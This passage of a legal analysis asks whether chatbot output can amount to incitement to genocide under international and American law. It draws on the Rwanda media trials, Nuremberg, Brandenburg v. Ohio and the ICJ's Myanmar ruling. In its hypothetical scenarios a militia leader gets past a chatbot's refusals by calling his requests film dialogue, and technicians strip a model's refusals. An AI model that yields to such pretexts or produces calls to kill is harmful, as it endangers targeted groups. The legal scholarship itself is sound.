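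In March 1994 *Kangura* and RTLM ran a competition whose questions sent readers back to earlier issues of the paper. The trial judges found that this had deliberately put those issues back into circulation, so that material from 1990 onwards could count as 1994 incitement. The appeals judges rejected that finding. A chatbot trained on a hostile archive differs because it writes new sentences from the old ones. A prosecutor could rely on the new sentences without having to show that anybody had gone back to the archive.

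International courts can sometimes punish hate speech that falls short of incitement. The appeals judges held that RTLM's hate speech after 6 April could form part of persecution, a crime against humanity, because it accompanied calls for violence during a massacre. They left open whether hate speech alone could ever be serious enough. Judge Meron argued in dissent that it should not be, partly because many countries protect such speech and governments could use a broader crime against their critics. Persecution also requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so a chatbot's hate speech in a country at peace would not qualify.

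### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The newest ruling on incitement concerns a state rather than an individual speaker. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the army's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, accusing Myanmar both of committing genocide and of inciting it. On 19 November 2026 the court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide during its "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it had found only that Serbia failed to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica.

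*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment and the dissent, says the judges accepted that the security forces had killed at least 10,000 people. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. The judges found three of the four alleged kinds of genocidal act proved, including killing and causing serious bodily or mental harm.

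The majority kept to the court's standard of "fully conclusive" evidence, which Marko Milanovic considers indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Much of the evidence came from two UN bodies. One, a fact-finding mission, had used a lower standard of proof, so the court treated its findings with some caution, though it considered the mission's methods rigorous. The court gave considerable weight to reports from the other, the IIMM, which collects evidence for prosecutions over crimes in Myanmar.

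No document ordered the destruction of the Rohingya. A divided International Court of Justice inferred the intent from circumstantial evidence, according to *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (Keitner, 2026). The majority concluded that an intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya was the only reasonable explanation of the army's conduct. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army. The court accepted that this group had attacked police and army posts, but found that many features of the operations did not fit a counter-insurgency campaign. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain its conduct.

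The International Court of Justice discusses hate speech twice in its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026). In paragraphs 153 to 168, it examines hate speech as part of the history of the Rohingya's treatment, first by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing and the armed forces he led, and then on the military's Facebook network. In paragraphs 402 to 404, it considers anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent, treating it as part of the general context together with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the population.

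The IIMM had described a covert network of this kind in 2024, linking 43 Facebook pages to the military, partly through shared administrators and internet addresses. It counted more than 10,000 hateful posts on those pages from the second half of 2017. Some of the pages looked like celebrity fan pages or ordinary news outlets, so their readers had no reason to think that soldiers ran them.

The court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, also lists among the findings that the military spread hate speech. The news agency AFP reported in *'Fuelling hatred'* (2026) that the ruling repeatedly named Min Aung Hlaing, now Myanmar's president, although he was not on trial.

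The court dealt with the incitement claim separately, in paragraphs 489 to 506. By 14 votes to one, it held that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

Myanmar lost on the other main claims. The court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. The court also found that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, by 11 votes to four, and had failed to pass the laws the Convention requires, by 14 to one. Myanmar must now investigate suspects, allow displaced Rohingya to return safely, and return or replace their property, or pay compensation where that is impossible. It has two years to report on what it has done.

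### Who could hear it

The judges in Akayesu's case decided whether incitement was "public" by looking at where the speaker made the call and whether the audience was selected or limited. They drew on the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, which had described public incitement as a call to a number of people in a public place, or to the general public through media such as radio and television. Akayesu's speech was clearly public, because he made it outdoors to a crowd that anyone could join.

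The case of the singer Simon Bikindi, one of Rwanda's best-known musicians, shows how differently the law can treat a large audience and a small one. RTLM often played his songs during the genocide. In December 2008, the trial judges found that the three songs in evidence distorted history to promote Hutu solidarity, that two of them encouraged ethnic hatred, and that propagandists used all three to incite killing in 1994. But the judges acquitted him over the songs because he had written them before 1994 and the prosecution did not prove that he wrote them to incite attacks or had any part in broadcasting them that year.

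The judges convicted Bikindi for what he said on a main road in Gisenyi prefecture in late June 1994. Travelling in a convoy with a loudspeaker, he called on the Hutu to rise up and exterminate the Tutsi, and on the way back he asked people whether they had been killing the "snakes". He was sentenced to 15 years, and the appeals judges upheld the sentence in March 2010. His songs must have reached far more people than the loudspeaker did, but on the road he made a plain call to kill in his own voice, and anyone nearby could hear it. A developer whose model somebody else uses for propaganda could compare itself to Bikindi as a songwriter, but the comparison weakens the more the developer knows about the later use.

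Callixte Kalimanzira, a senior official in the interior ministry, had urged men at roadblocks to kill Tutsi. A roadblock is a public place, and the trial judges convicted him of incitement in 2009. The appeals judges overturned that conviction in October 2010. They noted that every earlier incitement conviction at the tribunal had involved a large open gathering, the mass media or a loudspeaker over a wide area. Kalimanzira had spoken to the men guarding each roadblock, and the judges found no evidence that he was addressing anyone else. Judge Fausto Pocar dissented. The court upheld a conviction for aiding and abetting genocide and cut Kalimanzira's sentence from 30 years to 25.

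The appeals judges relied partly on the history of the Convention. An early draft from 1948 covered direct incitement "in public or in private". Governments then removed private incitement, which the judges understood to include conversations, private meetings and messages. People now use chatbots and messaging apps for these kinds of private communication, so this ruling is the precedent that makes it hardest to apply the crime to AI.

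A small audience does not always make a speech private. In the case of Callixte Nzabonimana, a former youth minister, the same appeals court confirmed in 2014 that the crime requires no minimum number of listeners. A speech in a market square is public even when few people are there. In Kalimanzira's case, it counted against the prosecution that he was talking to a defined group.

### The American rule

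The United States protects much speech that these courts would punish. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally. The film shows hooded figures burning a cross and Brandenburg warning that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

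The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and the words are likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the court protected a protester who had shouted, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take the street later, because it thought he was at worst advocating illegal action at some indefinite time.

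Neither imminence nor likelihood is an element of incitement to genocide. Mugesera spoke 17 months before the genocide began, so an American court would probably have protected his speech, and probably the *Kangura* articles as well. It could much more easily have punished Habimana's instructions to men who were already at roadblocks during the killing.

The United States has a law against directly and publicly inciting genocide, with a maximum sentence of five years. But when it joined the Convention in 1988, it declared that the treaty could not require anything the US Constitution forbids. American courts would therefore almost certainly apply the *Brandenburg* test to the statute. Since many of the largest AI companies and platforms are American, a prosecutor in another country may be asking for evidence or a suspect from the United States, where the same words are lawful.

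*Brandenburg* is also hard to apply to chatbots. Judges have usually applied it to a person facing a crowd, where they can ask what the crowd was about to do. A chatbot's operator does not know whether a user is at home or at a roadblock with a machete, yet the same answer could be protected in the first case and punishable in the second.

### A million private conversations

A chatbot could give inciting answers to a million people, each of whom sees only their own conversation. No single conversation would be public in the ordinary sense, and no international court seems to have decided whether the conversations would count as public when taken together.

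The Commission gave two reasons for treating public calls as especially dangerous: they make it more likely that at least one person will respond, and they encourage mob violence. The first reason applies fully to private conversations on a large scale. If each conversation has a probability *p* of prompting an attack, and the conversations are independent of each other, the probability that *n* of them prompt at least one attack is

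1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of leading someone to commit violence, the risk from a single conversation would be negligible. Over a million conversations, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the danger clearly grows with the number of conversations, whether or not the listeners can hear each other.

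A mob is harder to create through private conversations than through a broadcast. People are more likely to join in a killing if they expect their neighbours to do the same, and the men at the Kigali roadblocks knew that the men at the next roadblock had heard the same programme. A chatbot user does not know what the service has told anyone else. That would change if users posted their conversations, or if everyone knew that the service represented a particular station.

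A Canadian case gives some support for considering the conversations together. In the 1970s, John Ross Taylor and his party, the Western Guard, handed out cards with a Toronto phone number, and callers heard a recorded message attacking Jews. Each call was private. In *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Taylor* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law authorities had used to stop the messages. The law covered only repeated communication, which the court took as a sign that it was aimed at larger, public schemes for spreading hate. But that law was a human rights statute that did not require the messages to be public, whereas the crime of incitement to genocide does require this. Every caller also heard the same recording, while an AI system may say something different to each user.

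A chatbot's answers vary, and most users may never see one that incites violence. The operator could therefore argue that the service is public but the call to kill is not. Whether that argument works should depend on how often the chatbot produces such calls. If ordinary questions about the war regularly produced calls to kill, anyone who asked such a question was likely to receive one, and the service was in effect making the call to the public. The operator's argument would be much stronger if this happened in only one answer in a million. Investigators could estimate the frequency by checking the logs and putting the same questions to the chatbot many times.

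Kalimanzira's case and the deletion from the 1948 draft count against these arguments. Governments considered punishing private incitement and decided not to. The drafters could not have imagined a machine that holds a million conversations, but they knew about letters and telephones, which can also reach many people one at a time. The Rome Statute requires the ICC to interpret definitions of crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Another worry is practical, because if enough private messages add up to public speech, a government could use the same argument against the users of an encrypted messaging app.

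Whether a message is public should probably depend on who could have received it rather than on how many people did. A chatbot that anyone can open is closer to a radio station than to someone addressing a group of guards at a roadblock, even if each user gets a slightly different message. Under this test, a message sent to a closed list of recipients remains private, however long the list is. A court could reasonably disagree, particularly in The Hague, and a defendant in the first such case would have a strong argument that they had no fair warning of what the law prohibited.

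### The three scenarios

In scenario A, the messages are direct, because each one tells a man to kill his neighbours, and only the chatbot took them for film dialogue. They are probably not public. The militia leader chose every recipient and wrote to each privately, which is close to the private incitement that governments removed from the 1948 draft. The prosecution would do better to charge him with instigation and try to prove that particular messages contributed to particular killings. In scenario B, an answer that urges a listener to attack the minority and suggests where to find its members comes close to a direct call. Prosecutors would still have to show that listeners understood "attack" to mean killing or another genocidal act, which the station's archive could help to prove. The argument that the service is public is at its strongest here, because it is open to the station's whole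 audience and carries the station's name, provided that it gave such answers regularly. Scenario C is the easiest case, because the supporters' posts call for killing in plain words and anyone on the platform could read them. The posts were direct and public as soon as they went up, even though the supporters had only a few followers then. If the supporters also had genocidal intent, each of them had committed the crime before the ranking system showed the posts to anyone else. Under *Brandenburg*, an American court would protect even these posts unless the supporters intended to cause immediate violence and were likely to succeed.

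## Intent: what the speaker must want or know

Most legal systems distinguish four levels of fault, and the same broadcast can fall under any of them. Suppose a radio presenter reads out a family's address while militias are killing people in the streets. She acts with purpose if she reads it so that listeners will go there and kill the family. She acts with knowledge if she only wants to fill airtime but is practically certain that the militias are listening and will go and kill the family. She is reckless if she sees a serious risk of this and reads the address anyway. She is negligent if the risk never occurs to her but any careful presenter would have seen it.

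Incitement requires purpose. In *Prosecutor v. Ruggiu* (2000), the ICTR followed the Akayesu judgment and explained that the inciter must mean to prompt others to commit genocide and must also personally have genocidal intent. So even the first presenter is not guilty of incitement if she wants the family dead because of a quarrel over land. The Rome Statute sets a slightly lower standard for most other crimes, under which it is enough to know that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges held in 2009 that recklessness does not meet that standard.

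### Streicher, Fritzsche and Dietrich

The tribunal that convicted the propagandist Julius Streicher in 1946 acquitted another, the radio commentator Hans Fritzsche. To decide whether each man's propaganda made him a participant in crimes against humanity, the judges looked mainly at what he had called for and what he knew. They did not ask about genocidal intent, because genocide was not yet a crime in itself.

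Streicher had repeatedly called for extermination. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* records 23 articles in *Der Stürmer* that preached it between 1938 and 1941, and 26 more between August 1941 and September 1944, 12 of them by Streicher. On 25 December 1941 he wrote that extermination was the only way to end the danger he saw in the Jews. By then German units were shooting Jews in large numbers in the occupied Soviet Union.

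Julius Streicher, whom the Allies hanged in October 1946, testified at Nuremberg that he had known nothing about mass killings, but the judges did not believe him. His press photographer had visited the eastern ghettos in the spring of 1943. He also read a Jewish weekly, the *Israelitisches Wochenblatt*, which printed figures for the Jews deported and killed, including 700,000 in Poland. In November 1943 he quoted its statement that the Jews had virtually disappeared from Europe and added, "This is not a Jewish lie." He also claimed that he had only wanted discriminatory laws and perhaps a Jewish state abroad, but his own articles contradicted this.

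Fritzsche probably had the larger audience. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, he had a weekly radio programme, ran the propaganda ministry's division for the country's 2,300 daily newspapers from 1938, and took over its radio division in 1942. In antisemitic broadcasts, he blamed Jews for the war and said their fate had turned out "as unpleasant as the Führer predicted", according to the judgment as reproduced on the French history site PHDN. But the judges found that he had not urged persecution or extermination, and they saw no evidence that he knew about the killing in the east. He had twice tried to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed. They concluded that his aim was to rally support for Hitler and the war.

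That was a generous reading. Hitler had predicted in 1939 that a world war would bring the annihilation of Europe's Jews, so listeners who remembered the prediction may have heard approval of it. But approving of a crime is different from calling for it, and nobody had proved that Fritzsche knew the prediction was coming true. The Soviet judge dissented from the acquittal, and a German denazification court convicted Fritzsche in January 1947.

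The two men differed in their words, their knowledge and their aims, so it is hard to tell which difference would have been enough on its own. The case of Otto Dietrich, the Reich press chief, helps a little. Dietrich gave Fritzsche the daily instructions for the newspapers, and the judges had called Fritzsche "merely a conduit" for these instructions. In April 1949 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg convicted Dietrich of crimes against humanity.

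Most of the instructions that the tribunal quotes in Legal Tools' *Judgment* told editors which themes to push and which facts to leave out, but did not ask anyone to kill. An instruction from February 1940 confirmed a foreign report that Germany had transported 1,000 Jews to occupied Poland, but told editors to keep this confidential. In April 1944, newspapers were told to write at length about the supposed guilt of Hungary's Jews before mentioning the new measures against them. A directive to magazines in April 1943 went further and described the annihilation of Jewry as no loss to humanity. Dietrich's own witnesses admitted that he approved every release.

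The judges found that Dietrich's confidential instructions to editors were meant to enrage Germans against the Jews and to justify what the state was doing to them. They rejected the explanation that had led to Fritzsche's acquittal, that the propaganda served only to unite the country behind the war. Dietrich received seven years. His case suggests that a propagandist who knows about a persecution and works to make it acceptable can be guilty of taking part in it, even if he rarely calls for killing. The case would be a poor precedent for incitement, because the instructions were not public and most were not direct.

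### Reading intent from words

Defendants rarely admit to genocidal intent, so judges usually have to infer it, and they may do so only when it is the only reasonable inference. In Akayesu's case, the Rwanda tribunal considered the scale of the killings, whether the attackers had deliberately targeted Tutsi, and what Akayesu himself had said.

In the Media Case, the defendants' words were a large part of the evidence. According to a case note on the appeal, *Prosecutor v. Nahimana, Barayagwiza, and Ngeze. Case No. ICTR 99-52-A* (2009), the judges could rely on slogans calling for the extermination of the Tutsi, and on his forcing Tutsi women to dance naked, as evidence against Barayagwiza. For Ngeze, they could rely on all the articles and editorials in *Kangura*. The articles from before 1994 could not themselves be the crime, but they could help show what Ngeze wanted when he published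 the later ones.

Repetition is useful evidence of intent because a single outburst may come from anger, while someone who publishes the same call month after month has had time to reconsider. Context matters too. A prediction that none of the enemy will be left is stronger evidence of intent when the speaker knows that killings are under way than when the speaker makes it in peacetime.

Georges Ruggiu's guilty plea made this kind of inference unnecessary. According to the ICTR, Ruggiu, who joined RTLM in January 1994, admitted that during a tour of Kigali in mid-April he learned of a plan to destroy the Tutsi as a group. He also became aware that the station's broadcasts were contributing to the massacres, and he chose to stay. Around the same time he warned on air that rebels had infiltrated the Gikondo district. His editor-in-chief later told him that many people, including women and children,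 had died as a result.

These are mostly admissions of knowledge. His guilty plea established intent, because intent is an element of the crime. In a contested trial, his lawyers could have disputed it using three facts or claims: RTLM's manager had instructed him to use the phrase "go to work", the management had reprimanded him for not fully reflecting the station's policy, and he said that he had driven Tutsi children to safety under blankets in his jeep. The judges counted his lack of authority and his help to victims in his favour only when they set the sentence.

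This kind of inference works badly for machine-written text. If a chatbot gives the same call to kill in a thousand conversations, the repetition is evidence of how somebody trained or instructed it. Unless someone knew what the chatbot was writing, the repetition does not show that anyone reconsidered the message and decided to continue.

### The missing-intent argument

A defence lawyer could put the problem in four steps:

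1. Incitement requires genocidal intent.
2. A model has no intent that the law recognises.
3. The developer lacks genocidal intent.
4. Therefore, output that no human wanted has no inciter.

The first premise correctly states what the courts have held. The Genocide Convention does not specify the inciter's state of mind, so the Rwanda tribunal took the requirement from the definition of genocide. Some scholars would relax it. Alexander Greenawalt, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that someone who knowingly takes part in a campaign to destroy a group should be guilty of genocide even without sharing its aim. His rule would still not cover a careless developer who didn't know about the campaign. The premise also applies only to the inciter, because accomplices and superiors can be liable with a less guilty state of mind.

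The second premise holds too, because the ICC can try only human beings. It could not try a model even if researchers described the model as having goals. Anand (2024), in *Of Code and Consequence*, suggests that building moral rules into machines would give them the guilty mind that criminal law requires. That seems mistaken, because such a rule might make a model less likely to write a call to kill but would not make it blameworthy for writing one. The model's lack of intent does not clear the people around it, just as a child's innocence is no defence for a man who asks the child to deliver a poisoned cake.

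The third premise is probably true of every large commercial developer, but it is a claim about particular people, so a court would have to check it. Extremist groups can also train models. In scenario B, the broadcaster's technicians did some of the training, so they were partly in the developer's position.

Another question is how specific the intent must be. The judges cited 26 wartime articles against Streicher, 14 of which he had not written. They also cited a reader's letter he had published, which compared Jews to locusts. By the same reasoning, a person who trains a model to produce calls for extermination intends those calls, even though he cannot predict their wording. The comparison is imperfect because Streicher could read each article before it was printed. With a chatbot, prosecutors would have to infer the person's purpose from how he built the system, for example from the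 training texts he chose and the answers he rewarded.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, because they leave out the user, the deployer and the platform. The words "that no human wanted" make this omission easy to miss. If nobody in the chain had genocidal intent, then by definition nobody committed incitement, but the practical question is how often that will happen.

Sometimes no one will have the intent that incitement requires. According to xAI, nobody wanted Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. If a similar fault made a chatbot call for genocide, there would be no inciter during the first few hours, before anyone noticed. That is probably the right result for a crime meant to punish people who want a group destroyed, but it is harder to defend once someone at the company has seen the chatbot's statements in the logs.

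### Users, deployers and divided knowledge

A user who asks a model for a call to exterminate a group and then posts it, wanting readers to act on it, is an inciter in the ordinary sense. The model is his instrument, as a ghostwriter would be, and he is still an inciter if he left the wording to the model or cannot read the language he asked for. His requests may be better evidence of intent than prosecutors had in most of the Rwandan cases, because they record what he wanted before the text existed. A user who asks for a fierce campaign post, receives a call for extermination and publishes it unread is reckless at most, which is not enough for incitement.

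The deployer's position is more difficult because a deployer who discovers that its chatbot is urging murder can simply leave it running, whereas Streicher and Ruggiu kept writing and speaking after they knew about the killings. Anand points out that a draft of the Rome Statute contained a general rule on responsibility for omissions, which the final version left out. A prosecutor could reply that running a public service is an activity rather than an omission, because someone has to pay for the computers and keep them working.

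The conviction of Joseph Serugendo, a member of RTLM's board, is a partial precedent. He pleaded guilty to incitement and persecution and was sentenced to six years, according to Scoop's *Rwandan war crimes suspect sentenced to 6 years imprisonment by UN court*. He admitted giving technical assistance and moral support to keep the station broadcasting its message against the Tutsi. His case shows that a technician can be convicted of incitement, but he, like Ruggiu, pleaded guilty, and no contested trial settled how much a technician has to share the presenters' aims.

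A manager who knows about the output may not want genocide. He may leave the chatbot on because he expects the engineers to fix it or does not want to lose the audience. These explanations become less believable the longer the service runs after killings have started and the easier it would have been to stop it. If he rejected a ready fix, or had the technicians train the model to give more answers of the same kind, a court could reasonably infer that he wanted genocide.

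In a large company, the knowledge may also be divided among several people. Suppose a moderator has seen "go to work" in the chatbot's logs, a translator knows what the phrase means locally, and a regional manager knows that killings have begun. None of them alone knows that the chatbot is calling for murder, although together they have the facts that show it.

American courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved an instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find that a contractor knew of fraud by combining what innocent employees separately knew.

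Combining what a company's employees know would not help much in an incitement case, even if a court allowed it. It can establish knowledge, but genocidal intent is a purpose, and combining what three employees know cannot create a purpose that none of them has. The ICC cannot try companies, so it would in any case have to find one person who knew enough and wanted the killing. In practice, a memo that told an executive what all three employees knew would matter far more than any theory of corporate knowledge, which gives a cynical company a reason to make sure that nobody writes one.

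### Anand and Swart

Anand is one of two legal scholars who have proposed ways to close the gap. Anand promises amendments to the Rome Statute in the article's abstract but never drafts any, and the conclusion mentions amendment only as one option. An amendment would start by defining AI and separating systems under close human control from more autonomous ones. The proposal closest to a new liability rule borrows from company law, where judges can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold shareholders or directors liable for what a company did. Anand would hold individuals liable if they failed in their duty to program or monitor an AI system and it then foreseeably broke international criminal law. Creating or licensing the system would not be enough. Anand thinks judges could adopt this rule by analogy, without waiting for governments to amend the treaty.

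The comparison to piercing the corporate veil does not really fit. Piercing the veil removes a protection against a company's debts, and directors never had that protection against criminal charges. A court cannot convict them of incitement because they did not want genocide, and piercing the veil does not change that. Anand's rule would in effect replace purpose with negligence. A careless engineer could then be guilty of the same crime as propagandists who, like Streicher, deliberately call for genocide. Judges would also be making this change themselves, under a statute that tells them to interpret crimes strictly.

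A lower standard would also endanger legitimate speech. In 1985 the Danish journalist Jens Olaf Jersild broadcast an interview with the Greenjackets, a racist youth gang. Danish courts convicted him of helping the gang spread its insults, although he did not share its views. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 7 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, partly because his purpose was to inform the public. Under a negligence test for incitement, a journalist's purpose would no longer protect him. A company that ran a chatbot would have good reason to block all discussion of RTLM, even a student's questions, or to withdraw from countries where violence seemed likely and people most needed news.

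Mia Swart (2023), in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, goes further and proposes giving autonomous systems legal personality and making them strictly liable, meaning liable without any fault. Articles 1 and 25(1) of the Rome Statute would have to cover legal persons as well as human beings. The court could then impose fines and require guarantees that the conduct would not happen again. People who directed the machine could still be charged themselves.

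The case for this is partly that companies build large programs with large teams, so no single programmer may know the whole program or be able to predict what it will do. If liability depends on knowledge, people also have an incentive not to find out. Swart points out that the law already treats corporations as persons, that New Zealand has extended legal personality to lands and rivers, and that an Argentine judge granted it to an orangutan in 2015. A New York court refused to do the same for an elephant in 2022.

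Swart acknowledges the obstacles to strict liability. Judges in the ICC's Bemba case stated in 2009 that the Rome Statute does not endorse it, and national courts accept it for traffic offences but rarely for grave crimes. Swart answers that punishment is only one aim of international criminal law, and that strict liability can serve others, such as deterrence. The need to prove causation would limit its scope.

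Incitement is complete whether or not anyone acts on it, so the law does not require proof of harm. Under strict liability, a speaker without a guilty mind could therefore be liable whenever an audience understood the words as a call to genocide. A chatbot that accurately quoted a *Kangura* article to a historian might come close to meeting that test. The objection to strict liability is weaker for genocide itself, because someone must have suffered one of the acts listed in the Convention.

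It is also hard to see how anyone could punish a model, since it cannot fear a fine and has no money, so its owner would pay. It would be simpler to make the owner liable directly, and civil law can often do so without labelling anyone a perpetrator of genocide. One idea in Swart's amendments, letting the ICC try companies, does not depend on strict liability. France led an attempt to include this in the Rome Statute during the 1998 negotiations, but it failed, partly because many countries had no corporate criminal liability in their own law. Even if a future attempt succeeded, prosecutors would still have to decide whose intent counted as the company's.

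### The three scenarios

In scenario A, the militia leader wants the minority destroyed and uses the chatbot to that end. His request for film dialogue is a weak defence, because a film script does not need a list of real men and their villages. His intent is easy to show, but an incitement charge would probably still fail because the messages were private. The company's staff know only that some users get past the refusals, which is far from genocidal intent. Scenario B depends on what the managers knew and did. The removal of the refusals proves little by itself, because the technicians may have wanted franker political answers. If the managers read the calls to attack, knew that killings had begun and left the service running when they could have stopped it within minutes, a court could infer genocidal intent, especially if the station's own programmes had already called for extermination.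 If they never opened the logs, they were negligent or perhaps reckless, but their lack of intent protects them from conviction as inciters. The original developer is protected for the same reason in either case. In scenario C, the supporters who posted calls to kill the minority are the obvious defendants, and their repeated posts are evidence of intent. The platform's engineers wanted attention and advertising revenue. A profit motive does not rule out genocidal intent, as the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in the Jelisić case in 2001, but nothing in the scenario suggests that any employee also wanted the minority destroyed. Even an employee who saw what the ranking system was spreading would have knowledge without the purpose that incitement requires.

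## Causation: what must be shown between words and killings

Even after proving that a broadcaster wanted a group destroyed, a prosecutor may have to trace a killing back to a broadcast, depending on the charge. Instigation and complicity require that link, as does almost every civil claim for damages, but incitement does not.

### Why incitement needs no killing

In October 1948, while governments were drafting the Genocide Convention, the United States proposed removing incitement from the list of punishable acts, but lost the vote 27 to 16, with five abstentions. Many opponents said a treaty against genocide had to let courts punish incitement before anyone acted on it. The appeal judgment in the Media Case, the ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, relies on this history. In 1996 the International Law Commission drafted a code that would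 have punished incitement only if genocide followed, but the appeals judges held that this requirement did not reflect general international law.

The rule also treats two presenters alike when they make the same call with the same intent, even if soldiers happen to stop one of the audiences on its way. The drawback is that a court can imprison someone for words that changed nothing, so it matters a great deal how strictly the court applies the tests of directness, publicity and intent.

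A court may still treat the fact that genocide took place as one sign that the audience understood a speech as a call to commit it, according to the summary of *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2007) that the ICTR's judges read out in court.

Instigation makes the speaker responsible for the killing itself, so the prosecution must show that the prompting was "a factor substantially contributing" to what the killer did. It does not have to show that the killing depended on the prompting. The speaker can be liable even if the killer had other motives and other people urging him on. The judges did not say how large a contribution must be to count as substantial.

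Aiding and abetting also requires a substantial contribution, though the help can come before, during or after the crime. This is easiest to prove when the people involved were together. Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*, picked out Tutsi at roadblocks in Gisenyi and told the guards to search every vehicle and set aside anyone with a Tutsi identity card. He argued that giving instructions did not prove that anybody had followed them, but the judges upheld his conviction. A witness had seen the guards follow the instructions, whereas nobody could testify in the same way that *Kangura*'s readers had acted on what they read.

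### The people RTLM named

The trial judges had written in places as if RTLM's broadcasts contributed to the massacre of Tutsi in general. The appeals judges understood them to have established a link between the broadcasts and the killings only for particular people whom the station had named or persuaded to leave their hiding places.

They found four such cases from before 6 April 1994, and two of them failed because the prosecution had not properly proved the deaths. One concerned the children of the RPF supporter whose letter the editor-in-chief read out on 14 March. The only evidence that they had been killed came from the historian Jean-Pierre Chrétien, who had heard it from an investigator, who had heard it from the father. Chrétien was testifying as an expert, whose role is to help judges assess evidence, not to testify to disputed facts. The other case concerned a medical director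 in Cyangugu, whom RTLM had accused on 3 April of organising a meeting of Tutsi. A few days later, attackers reportedly burned him alive outside his house. The evidence was a short passage in a book whose author never testified.

The table sets out the two remaining early cases and the later ones.

| Victim | What RTLM broadcast | What happened next | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Shamukiga | His name, often, from December 1993 | Presidential Guard soldiers killed him on 7 April | Link not proved |
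| Daniel Kabaka | His name, from mid-March and again after 6 April | Gendarmes killed him a few days after 7 April | Link to the March broadcasts not proved |
| A witness's brother | His name, on 7 April | He died later, with his wife and seven children | Link upheld |
| Désiré Nsunguyinka | The licence number of his car, said to be carrying *Inkotanyi* | He died at a roadblock with three relatives | Link upheld |
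| Three priests | Their names, on 20 May | All three died, one of them 11 days later | Link upheld |
| Charles Kalinjabo | A call for Tutsi who were not *Inkotanyi* to join the Hutu at the roadblocks | He died at a roadblock | Link upheld |
| Neighbours of another witness | A call on 11 April for Tutsi to return home | They went home and died the same day | Link upheld |

The appeals judges gave two reasons for rejecting the link between RTLM's broadcasts and the killings of Shamukiga and Kabaka. First, the more time passes between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it is that something else caused the killing. Second, although many Rwandans listened to RTLM, no evidence showed that these killers had heard these broadcasts. Soldiers and gendarmes killed both men just after the president's assassination, and they may well have had their own orders.

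The later broadcasts were more specific, and several deaths followed quickly. The licence number is the clearest example, because guards at a roadblock could use it only if it had somehow reached them. But the results also differed partly because of how the defendants argued their appeals. Nahimana did not seem to dispute that the later broadcasts had contributed to killings, and Barayagwiza disputed it without giving reasons. The appeals judges therefore asked only whether the trial judges' conclusion had been unreasonable. They cited no evidence that the men who killed the priest 11 days after the broadcast had heard it. If the defendants had contested the link to each death, the judges might have overturned some of these findings.

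The evidence did not prove that *Kangura*'s 1994 issues contributed to the genocide. The trial judges had relied on witnesses who thought the paper created the climate for genocide, but those witnesses described attacks from 1990 and 1991, and none spoke about the effect of the 1994 issues. The appeals judges accepted that there was "probably a link" between Ngeze's work at the paper and the genocide, but a criminal conviction requires stronger proof.

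### But-for cause and the crime in between

Civil courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the English case of *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a doctor negligently sent away a night watchman who had been vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The man died, but his widow lost her claim because treatment would have come too late to save him.

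The but-for test requires a closer causal link than instigation does, although in common-law countries the claimant only has to show that the link is more likely than not. A broadcast could therefore contribute substantially to a killing without meeting the test, if the militia would have come anyway. Courts sometimes relax the test when several causes would each have been enough. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the person who lit one of them is still liable. In such cases, American courts often ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In Rwanda, orders from mayors, pressure from militias and RTLM's broadcasts often reached the same people, so this exception might matter more than the ordinary rule.

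The claimant must then show proximate cause, which limits liability to harm closely enough connected to the conduct. In many American courts, the main question is whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. Courts traditionally held that someone else's deliberate crime broke the connection, reasoning that a free adult is responsible for his own choices. Modern courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a yacht in the harbour. Britain's highest court held that the owner could sue the government, because the guards should have prevented the escape and the damage.

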